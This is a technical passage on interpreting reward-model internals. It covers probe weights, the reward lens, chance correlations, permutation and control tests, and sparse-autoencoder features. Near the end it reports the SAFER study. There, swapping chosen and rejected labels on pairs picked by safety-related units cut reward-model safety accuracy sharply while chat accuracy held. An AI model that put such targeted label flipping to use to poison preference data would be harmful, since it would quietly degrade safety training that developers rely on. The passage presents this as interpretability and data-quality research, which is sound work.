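Layers before the last have no w to read, so researchers sometimes interpret the weights of a fitted probe instead. These weights are poorly determined when features are correlated. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a variance of only 0.2, so a probe can move weight from one to the other without changing its predictions much. For example, if the true weights are (1, 0), the predictions of a probe with weights (0.5, 0.5) still correlate at 0.97 with the score.

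When features are correlated, noise in the data can shift their fitted weights a long way. The standard error of a least-squares weight is proportional to 1/√(1 − R_j²), where R_j² is the share of coordinate j's variance that the other coordinates predict. For two features correlated at 0.9, the standard error is 2.3 times as large as for uncorrelated features. In a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, the other 4,095 could easily predict 99% of one coordinate's variance, which would make the standard error of its weight 10 times as large.

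Ridge regression makes the weights more stable but biases them. Suppose the true weights are again (1, 0) and there is no noise. With 6,400 responses and λ = 640, ridge regression gives weights of about (0.73, 0.23). With λ = 6,400, it gives (0.37, 0.28), and its predictions still correlate at 0.98 with the score. As λ grows further, the weights become proportional to the features' covariances with the score. The penalty therefore moves the probe's weights from the filter towards the pattern. As a result, researchers who choose different values of λ may report different "important" features from the same data.

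*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), which discusses models of brain recordings, suggests interpreting only their prediction accuracy, not their weights. That seems sensible for probes of reward models too. A researcher who wants to report weights could refit the probe on resampled prompts and with several values of λ, then report only the weights that keep their sign and rough size.

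### Coordinates depend on the basis

Even exact weights for single coordinates depend on which axes describe the hidden state. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this for transformers that use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its length. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so the rotation passes through RMSNorm unchanged, and the next weight matrix or the output head can undo it. The *SliceGPT* method rotates the hidden states onto the directions of greatest variance and deletes the least important ones. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of the language model Llama-2 70B, which kept 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks.

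Rotating the axes of the two-feature example by 45 degrees changes the coordinates' weights and their correlations with the score. The new coordinates are (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2. With w = (1, 0), the old coordinates had weights of 1 and 0 and correlations of 1.00 and 0.90. The new ones both have a weight of 0.71, but their correlations are 0.97 and 0.22. Every response still gets the same score, and a least-squares probe that uses both coordinates has the same R squared.

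The proof shows that a rotated model would behave identically, but training could still favour some axes over others. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They matched each coordinate in one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. It averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and was higher with the models' own axes in all 12 comparisons. So the coordinates are not completely arbitrary, but the gap is small and gives little reason to think that coordinate 1,207 of a reward model has a meaning of its own. Projections onto w or onto a direction derived from contrasting responses avoid this problem because the direction rotates with the rest of the model.

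### Earlier layers and the reward lens

A high R squared is not guaranteed at layer 24 of 36. If a probe reaches one on new prompts, much of what determines the score is already linearly readable at that depth, but the later layers may not use that information the way the probe does, or at all.

There are two ways to follow the score through the layers. One is to apply the final w to every layer, which Nadaf calls the reward lens:

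r⁽ℓ⁾ = w·h⁽ℓ⁾ + b

Here h⁽ℓ⁾ is the last token's hidden state after layer ℓ, and r⁽ℓ⁾ is the score, leaving aside the final rescaling, that the response would get if the remaining layers added nothing. For a pair of responses, Nadaf subtracts the rejected response's r⁽ℓ⁾ from the preferred one's at each layer and records the first layer at which this difference reaches half its final value, expressed as a fraction of the model's depth.

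He compared Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 with ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 separate objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. ArmoRM also has 32 layers. The table gives the mean depth and the standard deviation across pairs:

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 200 | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 200 | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
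| Correctness | 200 | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 95 | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

In the Skywork model, half of the final difference appears only in the last three or four layers. Nadaf considers this consistent with a single preference mechanism assembled near the output, and attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its multiple objectives. The ArmoRM figures are harder to interpret because the model has no single w. Nadaf used the average of the 19 objective directions, which may not match the combination ArmoRM applies to a given prompt, and this alone could add to the spread in depths. He also skipped the final rescaling at intermediate layers, though he reports that including it barely changes the depths.

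### Fixed projection or refitted probe

The other way to follow the score is to fit a new probe at each layer. A low value from the reward lens at layer 16 could mean that the information isn't there yet, or that it lies along a direction other than w. A probe fitted at that layer can find the information along any direction.

Research on ordinary language models suggests that the direction often does change. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) studies the logit lens, which applies a language model's final output matrix to earlier layers, just as the reward lens applies w. On one example text, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The covariance of the hidden states also drifts steadily from layer to layer, so a matrix suited to the last layer may misread earlier ones. The tuned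 lens addresses this by passing the hidden state through a linear map, A⁽ℓ⁾h⁽ℓ⁾ + c⁽ℓ⁾, before applying the output matrix. The map is trained to reproduce the model's final output, and the tuned lens gave much better predictions than the logit lens at every depth.

Applying w to A⁽ℓ⁾h⁽ℓ⁾ + c⁽ℓ⁾ gives one weight per coordinate of h⁽ℓ⁾ plus a constant, which is a linear probe for the score. The refitted probe is therefore the reward model's version of the tuned lens, if we again ignore the final rescaling.

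The two methods can give very different results for the same model. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes for a language model's preferences were trained separately at each layer. Their correlation with the target was already about 0.6 at layer 2, and accuracy rose smoothly in later layers, but their weight vectors pointed in a consistent direction only from about layer 26. A fixed projection onto a late direction would probably have missed much of what the early probes detected. Some of the disagreement between early layers may come from unstable fitted weights rather than a real change in direction, and comparing patterns instead of weights would help to distinguish the two.

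Nadaf's figure of 0.90 therefore measures when the preference lines up with w, which may be well after it becomes readable. Dontsov and colleagues' refitted probes, for instance, predicted a process reward model's scores fairly well from its second layer. Running both methods on the Skywork model would show whether its last few layers compute the preference or mostly rotate existing information towards w. Neither method shows which components the score depends on, and Nadaf found that the components contributing most along w were often not the ones whose replacement changed the score most.

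### Probing the original language model

A probe on the reward model's hidden states may succeed because of features that the original language model had before reward training. The control is to run the same 8,000 responses through the original language model, save the hidden states at the same layers and token, and fit probes to predict the reward model's scores from those states, with the same split by prompt.

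Suppose the within-prompt R squared at layer 24 is 0.60 for the reward model and 0.50 for the original model. Most of the information the probe reads was available before reward training, and only the difference of 0.10 could be due to that training. The reward model may still use all of this information, because training can change the later layers so that they use what the original model computed for other purposes. The comparison has to be made before the last layer, because the reward model's R squared there is 1 by construction.

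The original model will probably do well. Belrose and colleagues applied a tuned lens fitted on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, it worked about as well as a lens fitted on Vicuna, so fine-tuning had hardly changed the representations the lens uses. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), responses with more similar deep-layer hidden states in the language model being trained tended to get more similar scores from a separate reward model.

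Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, come close to running the control, but they predict correctness instead of reward scores. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model from which Skywork built its reward model, solve 3,000 maths problems, and averaged its hidden states over each solution. A linear classifier could tell correct from incorrect solutions about 80% of the time at every layer. Some of that accuracy may come from telling easy problems from hard ones, which is a difference between prompts. But they also trained a linear scorer on the hidden states of the models that wrote the solutions and used it for best-of-n sampling, which compares only solutions to the same problem. Its choices were correct 57.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.9% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The scorer had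 the advantage of training on correctness labels for 6,000 problems from the same dataset. Even so, the hidden states of models with no reward head contained linearly readable information that distinguishes good solutions from bad ones.

For general human preferences, the signal is much weaker. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, probed Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model not trained as a reward model, on pairs of chatbot replies that people had compared. A linear probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs, while always picking the longer reply was right in 51.8%. The first version of the paper had reported 84.5% for the linear probe and 95.2% for a more complex one. Kirin withdrew both figures after finding that the linear probe's test data came from its own training pairs, and that the complex probe had learned to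 favour whichever reply came first, which in the test was always the preferred one. Errors like these in a base-model control would greatly inflate the base model's apparent accuracy, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that reward training had added nothing.

The original model also affects the scores themselves. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that reward models rank responses written by their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for training data. A feature that identifies text from that base model could then correlate with the score, and the control would help trace it to the original model.

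## How high a correlation can chance alone produce?

Running the procedure on one layer gives 4,096 correlations with the reward score. Even if no coordinate were related to the score, the correlations would scatter around zero and the highest would stand out. Its size would depend mostly on the number of responses.

### One feature, then 4,096

When a single feature is unrelated to the score and both are normally distributed, their squared correlation across n independent responses follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2, a classical result that *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) cites. Its mean is 1/(n − 1), so the standard error of a chance correlation is about 1/√n, or 0.045 for 500 responses and 0.011 for 8,000.

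About 5% of chance correlations lie more than two standard errors from zero. With 8,000 responses, some 205 of 4,096 unrelated coordinates would therefore exceed 0.022 in absolute value and pass the usual significance test. The largest of d unrelated correlations is roughly

√(2 ln d / n)

The tail of a normal distribution shrinks like e^(−z²/2), so only about one value in d lies more than √(2 ln d) standard errors from zero. For d = 4,096, that is 4.1 standard errors, or a correlation of 0.18 with 500 responses and 0.046 with 8,000.

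The formula's estimates are slightly high. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, give a limiting distribution in which n times the squared maximum correlation centres near 2 ln d − ln ln d, which lowers the two figures to 0.17 and 0.043. Under the same distribution, the maximum exceeds about 0.20 in only 5% of pure-noise datasets with 500 responses, and about 0.049 in 5% of those with 8,000. Searching all 36 layers instead of one multiplies d by 36 but raises the rough formula's estimate for 8,000 responses only from 0.046 to 0.055, because the formula uses the logarithm of d.

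These results assume independent responses, uncorrelated features and no heavy tails. Coordinates of a hidden state are correlated, but this is the least worrying of the three problems. Correlated features give fewer separate chances of a high value, so the formula tends to overestimate the maximum correlation. When Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 features, half of them correlated at 0.8 with one another, the maximum did not depend very strongly on the correlation. The shape of the score's distribution matters little if the features are independent and normal, since *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (2015) proves a similar limit for any score distribution in that case. The assumption of independent responses is the one that fails badly.

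### Clustering by prompt

Standardise the feature and the score, and add up their products over the m responses to one prompt. If the two are unrelated, the variance of this sum has m terms equal to 1, one for each response, and m(m − 1) terms for pairs of responses. Each pair contributes the correlation between two responses' feature values times the correlation between their scores. These two correlations are the shares of variance that lie between prompts, which statisticians call intraclass correlations (ICC). The variance is therefore larger than it would be for independent responses by the factor

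1 + (m − 1) · ICC_x · ICC_y

Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the same factor for the variance of a regression slope, with the regression error in place of the score. They assume equal correlation between all members of a cluster, and say the factor is approximate unless the clusters are the same size and the feature is constant within each. In their example, a study of 18,946 workers in 49 US states, the errors correlated at only 0.032 within states, but there were so many workers per state that the factor was 13.3 for any variable measured at the state level.

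With 16 responses per prompt and both shares at 0.5, the factor is 1 + 15 × 0.25 = 4.75, so 8,000 responses count as about 1,700 independent ones. With both shares at 0.8, as in the earlier worked example, they count as about 750.

| Data | Effective number of responses | Standard error for one feature | Largest of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 independent responses | 500 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| 8,000 independent responses | 8,000 | 0.011 | 0.046 |
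| 500 prompts × 16, pooled, shares of 0.5 | 1,684 | 0.024 | 0.10 |
| 500 prompts × 16, pooled, shares of 0.8 | 755 | 0.036 | 0.15 |
| 500 prompts × 16, within prompts | 7,500 | 0.012 | 0.047 |

The last row is another reason to prefer within-prompt correlations. Subtracting each prompt's averages reduces the effective sample size by one response per prompt, or 500 in total, and removes the rest of the clustering, as long as the 16 responses differ. A pooled correlation of 0.08 could easily be the largest of 4,096 chance correlations, but a within-prompt correlation of that size almost certainly isn't.

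### Regression on noise

A probe that combines all the coordinates can fit noise much more closely. StatProofBook's *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination* gives the expected R squared of a least-squares regression on unrelated features as (p − 1)/(n − 1), where p is the number of coefficients including the constant. With 4,096 coordinates and 8,000 responses, this is 4,096/7,999, or 0.51, so the probe's predictions would have a correlation of about 0.72 with scores that are pure noise.

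*Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis* (Soch, 2025) provides a formula that gives a standard deviation of 0.008 for R squared, so almost every noise dataset of this size would produce a value between 0.49 and 0.53. Both formulas assume normally distributed noise and measure R squared on the responses used for fitting. The running example fits its probe to 6,400 responses, which raises the R squared expected from noise to 0.64, and with 500 responses it would be 1.

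The fit disappears on new prompts. If the features are normally distributed, the probe fitted to 6,400 responses would have an average R squared of about −1.8 on new data, because its predictions would be noise with more variance than the scores. The ridge penalty brings the R squared closer to zero on both the new data and the fitting data, but it would still be positive on the fitting data.

Some researchers first pick a few promising coordinates and then fit a probe to those alone. This reduces overfitting less than one might expect, because the search is itself a kind of fitting. Fan and colleagues give an approximation by which, with 8,000 responses, the best 25 of 4,096 unrelated coordinates would together reach a correlation of about 0.17, four times the correlation of the best single coordinate. In their own example, an automatic method chose 25 of 47,292 other measurements to predict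 the activity of one gene in 90 people, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the real values. On pure noise, the best single measurement would already reach about 0.45, and each further one could explain about a fifth of the remaining variance, so 25 could easily match 0.92.

### Selecting and measuring on the same data

Brain-imaging researchers argued publicly about this in 2009. A functional MRI scan records a signal related to blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) asked researchers how they had obtained their correlations between brain activity and traits such as anxiety. For 28 of 53 articles, the researchers had selected voxels that correlated with the trait, then used the same data to report the correlation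 in those voxels. Many of the published correlations exceeded 0.74, roughly the highest value Vul and colleagues thought possible given the measurement error in scans and questionnaires.

To show how the method works on noise, Vul and colleagues correlated temperatures at a weather station in Alaska with 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The stocks they selected had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature.

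The replies to Vul et al. (2009) mostly disputed the diagnosis. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) argues that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid one-step test rather than an invalid two-step procedure. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, call Vul et al.'s argument overstated and say it comes down to familiar points, such as the need to account for multiple tests. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agrees that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blames small samples combined with strict thresholds. For example, with 20 people and a threshold of p < 0.001, a voxel passes only if its sample correlation is at least 0.68, whatever the true correlation is.

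These positions are more compatible than the tone of the exchange suggests, because a properly corrected test can establish that a correlation isn't zero even when the reported value is much too high. This can also happen with hidden states. Suppose a coordinate has a true correlation of 0.10 with the score, and a researcher reports only correlations above the 5% cut-off for the best of 4,096. With 500 independent responses, the cut-off is 0.20, so the coordinate passes in only 1% or 2% of samples, and the reported value is then at least about twice the true one. With 8,000 independent responses, the cut-off is 0.049, the coordinate nearly always passes, and the inflation is negligible.

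Vul and colleagues recommend using half the data to select voxels and the other half to measure the correlation. In the running example, a researcher can choose a coordinate on the 400 fitting prompts and report its correlation on the 100 test prompts. Because the researcher tests only one coordinate, the right comparison is the standard error for a single feature, which is about 0.026 for a within-prompt correlation over 1,600 responses.

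A researcher who wants a list of coordinates can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of unrelated coordinates in the list. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the d p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/d, and keeps the coordinates with the k smallest p-values. Here q is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. With q = 0.05 and d = 4,096, a list of 1,000 coordinates requires the thousandth p-value to be no higher than 0.012, and about 50 of the 1,000 could be false. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below q if the p-values are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. The p-values must also be correct, so those for pooled correlations have to allow for clustering. The procedure doesn't correct the sizes of the correlations, which still have to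 be estimated on fresh prompts.

### Shuffled scores

Shuffling the scores gives a cut-off without assumptions about tails or correlations between coordinates. The researcher shuffles the scores, recomputes all 4,096 correlations, and records the largest absolute value. After repeating this 1,000 times, the researcher uses the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cut-off. The hidden states do not change, so any unusual properties they have affect the shuffled results as well as the real ones.

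How one shuffles the scores depends on the correlation being tested. For a within-prompt correlation, one shuffles the 16 scores within each prompt. For a pooled correlation, one moves each prompt's 16 scores as a set to another prompt. Shuffling all 8,000 scores freely would break up these sets and give the cut-off for 8,000 independent responses, which is less than half the correct value when both between-prompt shares are 0.5.

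The same control works for a fitted probe if the researcher refits it after each shuffle. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times and reports 1 − (real error / average shuffled error), which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one no better than its control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* shuffles labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, much like shuffling within prompts. It measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 of its main probes scored higher than their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

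### Control tasks

A probe can also do well on new data by memorising something from its training data that recurs there. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising individual words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

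| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4.

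For a reward model, one could assign each opening word a random number and use it as the score of every response that starts with that word. Opening words recur across prompts, so a probe can learn this task even when the training and test prompts differ. A good result would show that the probe can exploit surface wording, but not that it did so when predicting the real scores.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that random tags don't isolate what the probe itself learns, because the hidden states may already contain the identity of each word. Its own method had 74.48% accuracy on a similar control and would have ranked as the least selective, although its other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, and it also counts against *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that takes high selectivity to mean the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".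 A probe that predicted the score from response length alone could have high selectivity when the control is random numbers.

### A few extreme values

Extreme values can make a correlation misleading even when the sample is large. Nadaf reports a case from ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 objectives. For one pair of responses about correctness, he compared two measures of importance across the model's 64 components (its attention blocks and MLPs). The Pearson correlation was +0.42 (p = 0.0005) and the Spearman correlation was +0.125 (p = 0.33). He introduces this as an example of the two coefficients having opposite signs, but both are positive. His explanation that single extreme components drive the Pearson correlation is still plausible.

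A single outlier among the 64 components could produce a high Pearson correlation. Suppose the other 63 show no correlation, and the outlier lies 6.8 standard deviations above their mean on both measures. The Pearson correlation over all 64 is then 0.42, while the Spearman correlation is only about 0.05. The p-value of 0.0005 doesn't rule this out, because the standard calculation assumes roughly normal data.

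*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a handful of coordinates in transformer hidden states that reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activation was around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while activations in Llama-3-8B reached only 30 to 40 in the final layers.

An activation's size alone does not produce a correlation. These massive activations occur at a single token position and hardly change between inputs, so they often have little effect on features read at the last token. They can still affect features averaged over tokens. If a coordinate is 8,000 at one token and near zero elsewhere, its average is about 27 over 300 tokens and 13 over 600, so the average becomes a measure of length. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes massive activations from outlier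 features, which are large along a whole channel (a coordinate across many tokens) and so may well appear at the last token too.

A coordinate that is extreme for only a few responses causes the most trouble. Suppose it has the same large value for 10 of 8,000 responses and varies slightly around zero for the rest, with no relation to the score. If those 10 responses score three standard deviations above the mean, Pearson is about 0.11, more than twice the largest value expected by chance among 4,096 independent coordinates. Spearman is about 0.004. The Pearson value may reflect something real about the 10 responses, but the coordinate does not help predict the score for the other 7,990. Heavy tails also make the formula for the maximum less reliable, as Fan and colleagues warn, so a shuffled cut-off is safer for such coordinates. It also helps to recompute Pearson without the most extreme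 responses and to check whether those responses all belong to one prompt.

### Testing on new prompts

Suppose a probe fitted to layer 24 on the 400 fitting prompts has a within-prompt correlation of 0.75 with the score on the 100 test prompts. To get an interval for this correlation, the researcher keeps the probe fixed and resamples the test prompts, each with all its responses. The probe stays fixed because resampling all the prompts before splitting and refitting could put copies of the same prompt in both the fitting and test sets. If the interval stays far above the shuffled cut-off, and Spearman is about as high as Pearson, chance is no longer a reasonable explanation. The score is then linearly decodable from layer 24, meaning that a fixed weighted sum of the coordinates predicts which responses to a new prompt will score higher, as long as the prompt and responses are drawn in the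 same way as those in the test.

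## Do features learned by sparse autoencoders make the correlation easier to interpret?

A researcher can fit a probe that predicts the score well on new prompts and still not know which properties of a response the probe relies on. The prediction is a weighted sum of 4,096 coordinates, and a single coordinate rarely has one meaning. A sparse autoencoder replaces these coordinates with a larger set of units, and nearly all of them are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each unit will match something a person can name.

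### Why a coordinate has several meanings

Marks and colleagues give the usual explanation, which is that models represent more properties of text than they have coordinates. Researchers call this superposition. This works because most properties are absent from most texts, so only a few have to share the space at once.

Suppose a model has to represent three properties with two coordinates. It could use the direction (0.71, 0.71) for computer code, (−0.97, 0.26) for apologies and (0.26, −0.97) for web addresses. Both coordinates then respond to all three properties. The projection onto the code direction is 1 for a text with code and −0.5 for a text with an apology or a web address, so replacing negative values with zero gives a result that is positive only for texts with code. If a text contains both code and an apology, the projection falls to 0.5 because the three properties share two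 coordinates.

Interference is much lower with 4,096 coordinates. Two random directions have a cosine of around 0.016 (it is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones), so a hidden state can represent far more than 4,096 properties with little interference.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first half of the network, the encoder, computes an activation for each of M units from the hidden state h:

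a = ReLU(W(h − c))

W is a matrix with one row per unit, c is a learned vector, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the hidden state from the activations:

ĥ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_M d_M

Each unit therefore has an activation aᵢ, which changes from text to text, and a direction dᵢ, which stays fixed. Training adjusts W, c and the directions to minimise

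‖h − ĥ‖² + α(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_M)

over a large collection of hidden states. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most activations to zero. A common alternative, the TopK autoencoder, drops the second term and keeps only the K largest activations. Zhang and colleagues use this version, with settings that give 65,536 units for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and allow 192 of them to be active at once.

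Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels, so its features come without names. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what those texts have in common.

### Four ways to rank a unit

No one can read 65,536 descriptions, so researchers first rank the units by their importance to the score. At least four quantities can serve, and they can disagree completely:

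- **Correlation.** This is the correlation between aᵢ and the reward score, as for any other feature.
- **Chosen minus rejected.** This is the unit's mean activation on the responses that labelers chose, minus its mean on those they rejected. It depends on the labelers' choices and doesn't use the score at all.
- **Alignment with the reward head.** This is w·dᵢ, the number of points by which the score changes when aᵢ rises by 1 and everything else stays fixed. It comes from the weights alone, so it can be large for a unit that is never active.
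- **Ablation effect.** The researcher subtracts aᵢdᵢ from the hidden state and records the change in the score.

The last two are closely related if the autoencoder reads the last hidden state. Writing e for the reconstruction error h − ĥ and substituting into r = w·h + b gives

r = a₁(w·d₁) + a₂(w·d₂) + … + w·c + w·e + b

Ablating unit i therefore changes the score by exactly −aᵢ(w·dᵢ). For a unit at an earlier layer, the researcher has to rerun the later layers to find the effect, and w·dᵢ may predict it poorly because those layers can move information from one direction to another.

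Suppose 8,000 independent responses form 4,000 pairs, and the score has a standard deviation of 2. Two units, one rare and one common, each have an activation of 1 whenever they are active. The rare unit detects threats, which lower a response's score by three points. The common unit has no effect on the score but tends to be active alongside another unit that raises it.

| | Rare unit | Common unit |
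|---|---|---|
| Active on chosen responses | 1 | 2,200 |
| Active on rejected responses | 7 | 1,800 |
| Correlation with the score | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| Chosen minus rejected | −0.0015 | 0.10 |
| Alignment with the reward head | −3 | 0 |
| Change in score when ablated, where active | +3 | 0 |

For a unit that is either on or off, the correlation is δ√(p(1 − p))/s, where p is the share of responses on which it is active, δ is the gap in mean score between responses with and without it, and s is the standard deviation of the score. The rare unit has δ = −3 but p = 0.001, so its correlation is −0.047, about the size of the largest correlation expected by chance among 16,384 units. A developer who ranked units by correlation would miss it, even though a threat lowers the score by 1.5 standard deviations. Averaging the ablation effect over all 8,000 responses would also hide it, because the average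 is only 0.003 points.

### Early studies

Marks and colleagues looked for a feedback signal inside small language models that they had fine-tuned on feedback, without a separate reward model. In their sentiment task, the reward was the sum of human sentiment ratings for the words in a text, divided by 5. They trained autoencoders on the MLP activations of the five layers that fine-tuning had changed most. They then fitted a linear regression to the reconstructed activations to predict the distance between a model's activations on a sentence such as "That movie was great" and its activations on a neutral version of the sentence. They gave this distance a minus sign for negative words.

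They compared the predictions with the human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.093 for Pythia-160m, so the probe ordered about 55% of pairs correctly. It was 0.042 and 0.023 for two other models, neither significantly different from zero. Yet the predictions had the right sign for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative words. With equal numbers of positive and negative words, signs this accurate would alone give a tau of about 0.3 or more, so the two results are hard to reconcile unless nearly all the words had the same sign.

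On models trained for helpfulness or toxicity, probes that only distinguished positive from negative feedback were at least 99.8% accurate. This task was probably easy, since a language model had written the positive and negative versions of each text, and a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in the probe's input for one of the probed models.

Marks and colleagues also had GPT-4 pick out units whose descriptions fitted the sentiment task, and then removed those units. The average reward for completions fell from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 for a smaller model, and didn't change for the third model. These drops would be easier to interpret if compared with the effect of removing the same number of unrelated units.

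Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a reward model built on GPT-J, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They trained autoencoders with about 32,000 units on each of six layers. They screened the units with attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an ablation from the gradient of the score. At the last hidden state, the gradient is w and the estimate is exact. They then ablated the 300 most promising units one at a time, which took roughly a hundredth of the compute needed to ablate all of them.

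One unit was active on the phrase "I don't know", and ablating it raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Several units were active on pieces of web addresses, such as "https" or the slash after ".com", and the model scored made-up addresses lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer raised its score. Riggs and Brinkmann found four units active on parts of that exchange, including one for the punctuation after "thank you".

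Ablating the relevant units usually closed only part of the score gap between two responses. For web addresses, even ablating the top five did not close it. The search also found units for film titles and famous names, but Riggs could not change the score by writing prompts around them. The search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 155,000, so it would miss units that matter mainly for pairs with smaller gaps.

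One commenter objected that developers already find such quirks by reading high-scoring responses, guessing what they share and editing a response to check. Riggs replied that an edit often changes several things at once (shortening a response can also remove its final full stop, for example) and that units can show what else has changed. That seems a real advantage, but he and Brinkmann did not compare the two methods. Another commenter counted strings in the training data. "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred response in 199, so counting would have suggested the result about web addresses. The counts for "I don't know" were 230 and 165, so they would have been a much weaker hint.

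The same commenter pointed out that the short test dialogues were unlike the training data, so they might show only that the model scores unusual text badly. Riggs thought this was probably true of the "thank you" prompts. The objection applies less to the ablation on "I don't know", because that response came from the preference dataset.

### Using units to choose training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, rank units by the difference between chosen and rejected responses. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs related to safety, and autoencoders with 16,384 units, of which 64 can be active at once. For each unit they added up the activations at the last token of every sentence, giving a total A⁺ for chosen responses and A⁻ for rejected ones, and computed

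s = (A⁺ − A⁻) / (A⁺ + A⁻ + C)

where C is the average of A⁺ + A⁻ over all units. With 8,000 responses, 64 active units and activations of 1, C would be about 31. The rare unit in the table would then get −0.15 and the common one 0.10, so this ranking would find the unit that correlation missed. However, a unit unrelated to the labels would also split 7 to 1 or worse about 7% of the time, so an autoencoder with many rare units will produce plenty of false alarms. The totals also grow with the number of sentences. If rejected responses tend to be longer, units with no connection to safety will seem to favour rejection.

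Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the top units for relevance to safety and kept the 32 with the highest rating. They used these to score each preference pair, this time dividing by length. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table gives accuracy on two parts of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, after they swapped 5% of the labels:

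| How they chose the pairs | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels swapped | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By difference in reward score | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By safety units | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Choosing which labels to swap by safety units damaged safety the most and left chat performance intact. Swapping 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1%. When GPT-4o-mini ranked the pairs by reading them, swapping 5% lowered safety accuracy only to 91.9% but also lowered chat accuracy to 76.8%. This is some evidence that units can provide information that reading the text doesn't, although a stronger model with a better prompt might have done as well.

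Removing bad data helped less. Dropping the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Removing different numbers of pairs at random gave the smaller model accuracies from 91.2% to 93.0%, so a two-point improvement is not much larger than the random variation.

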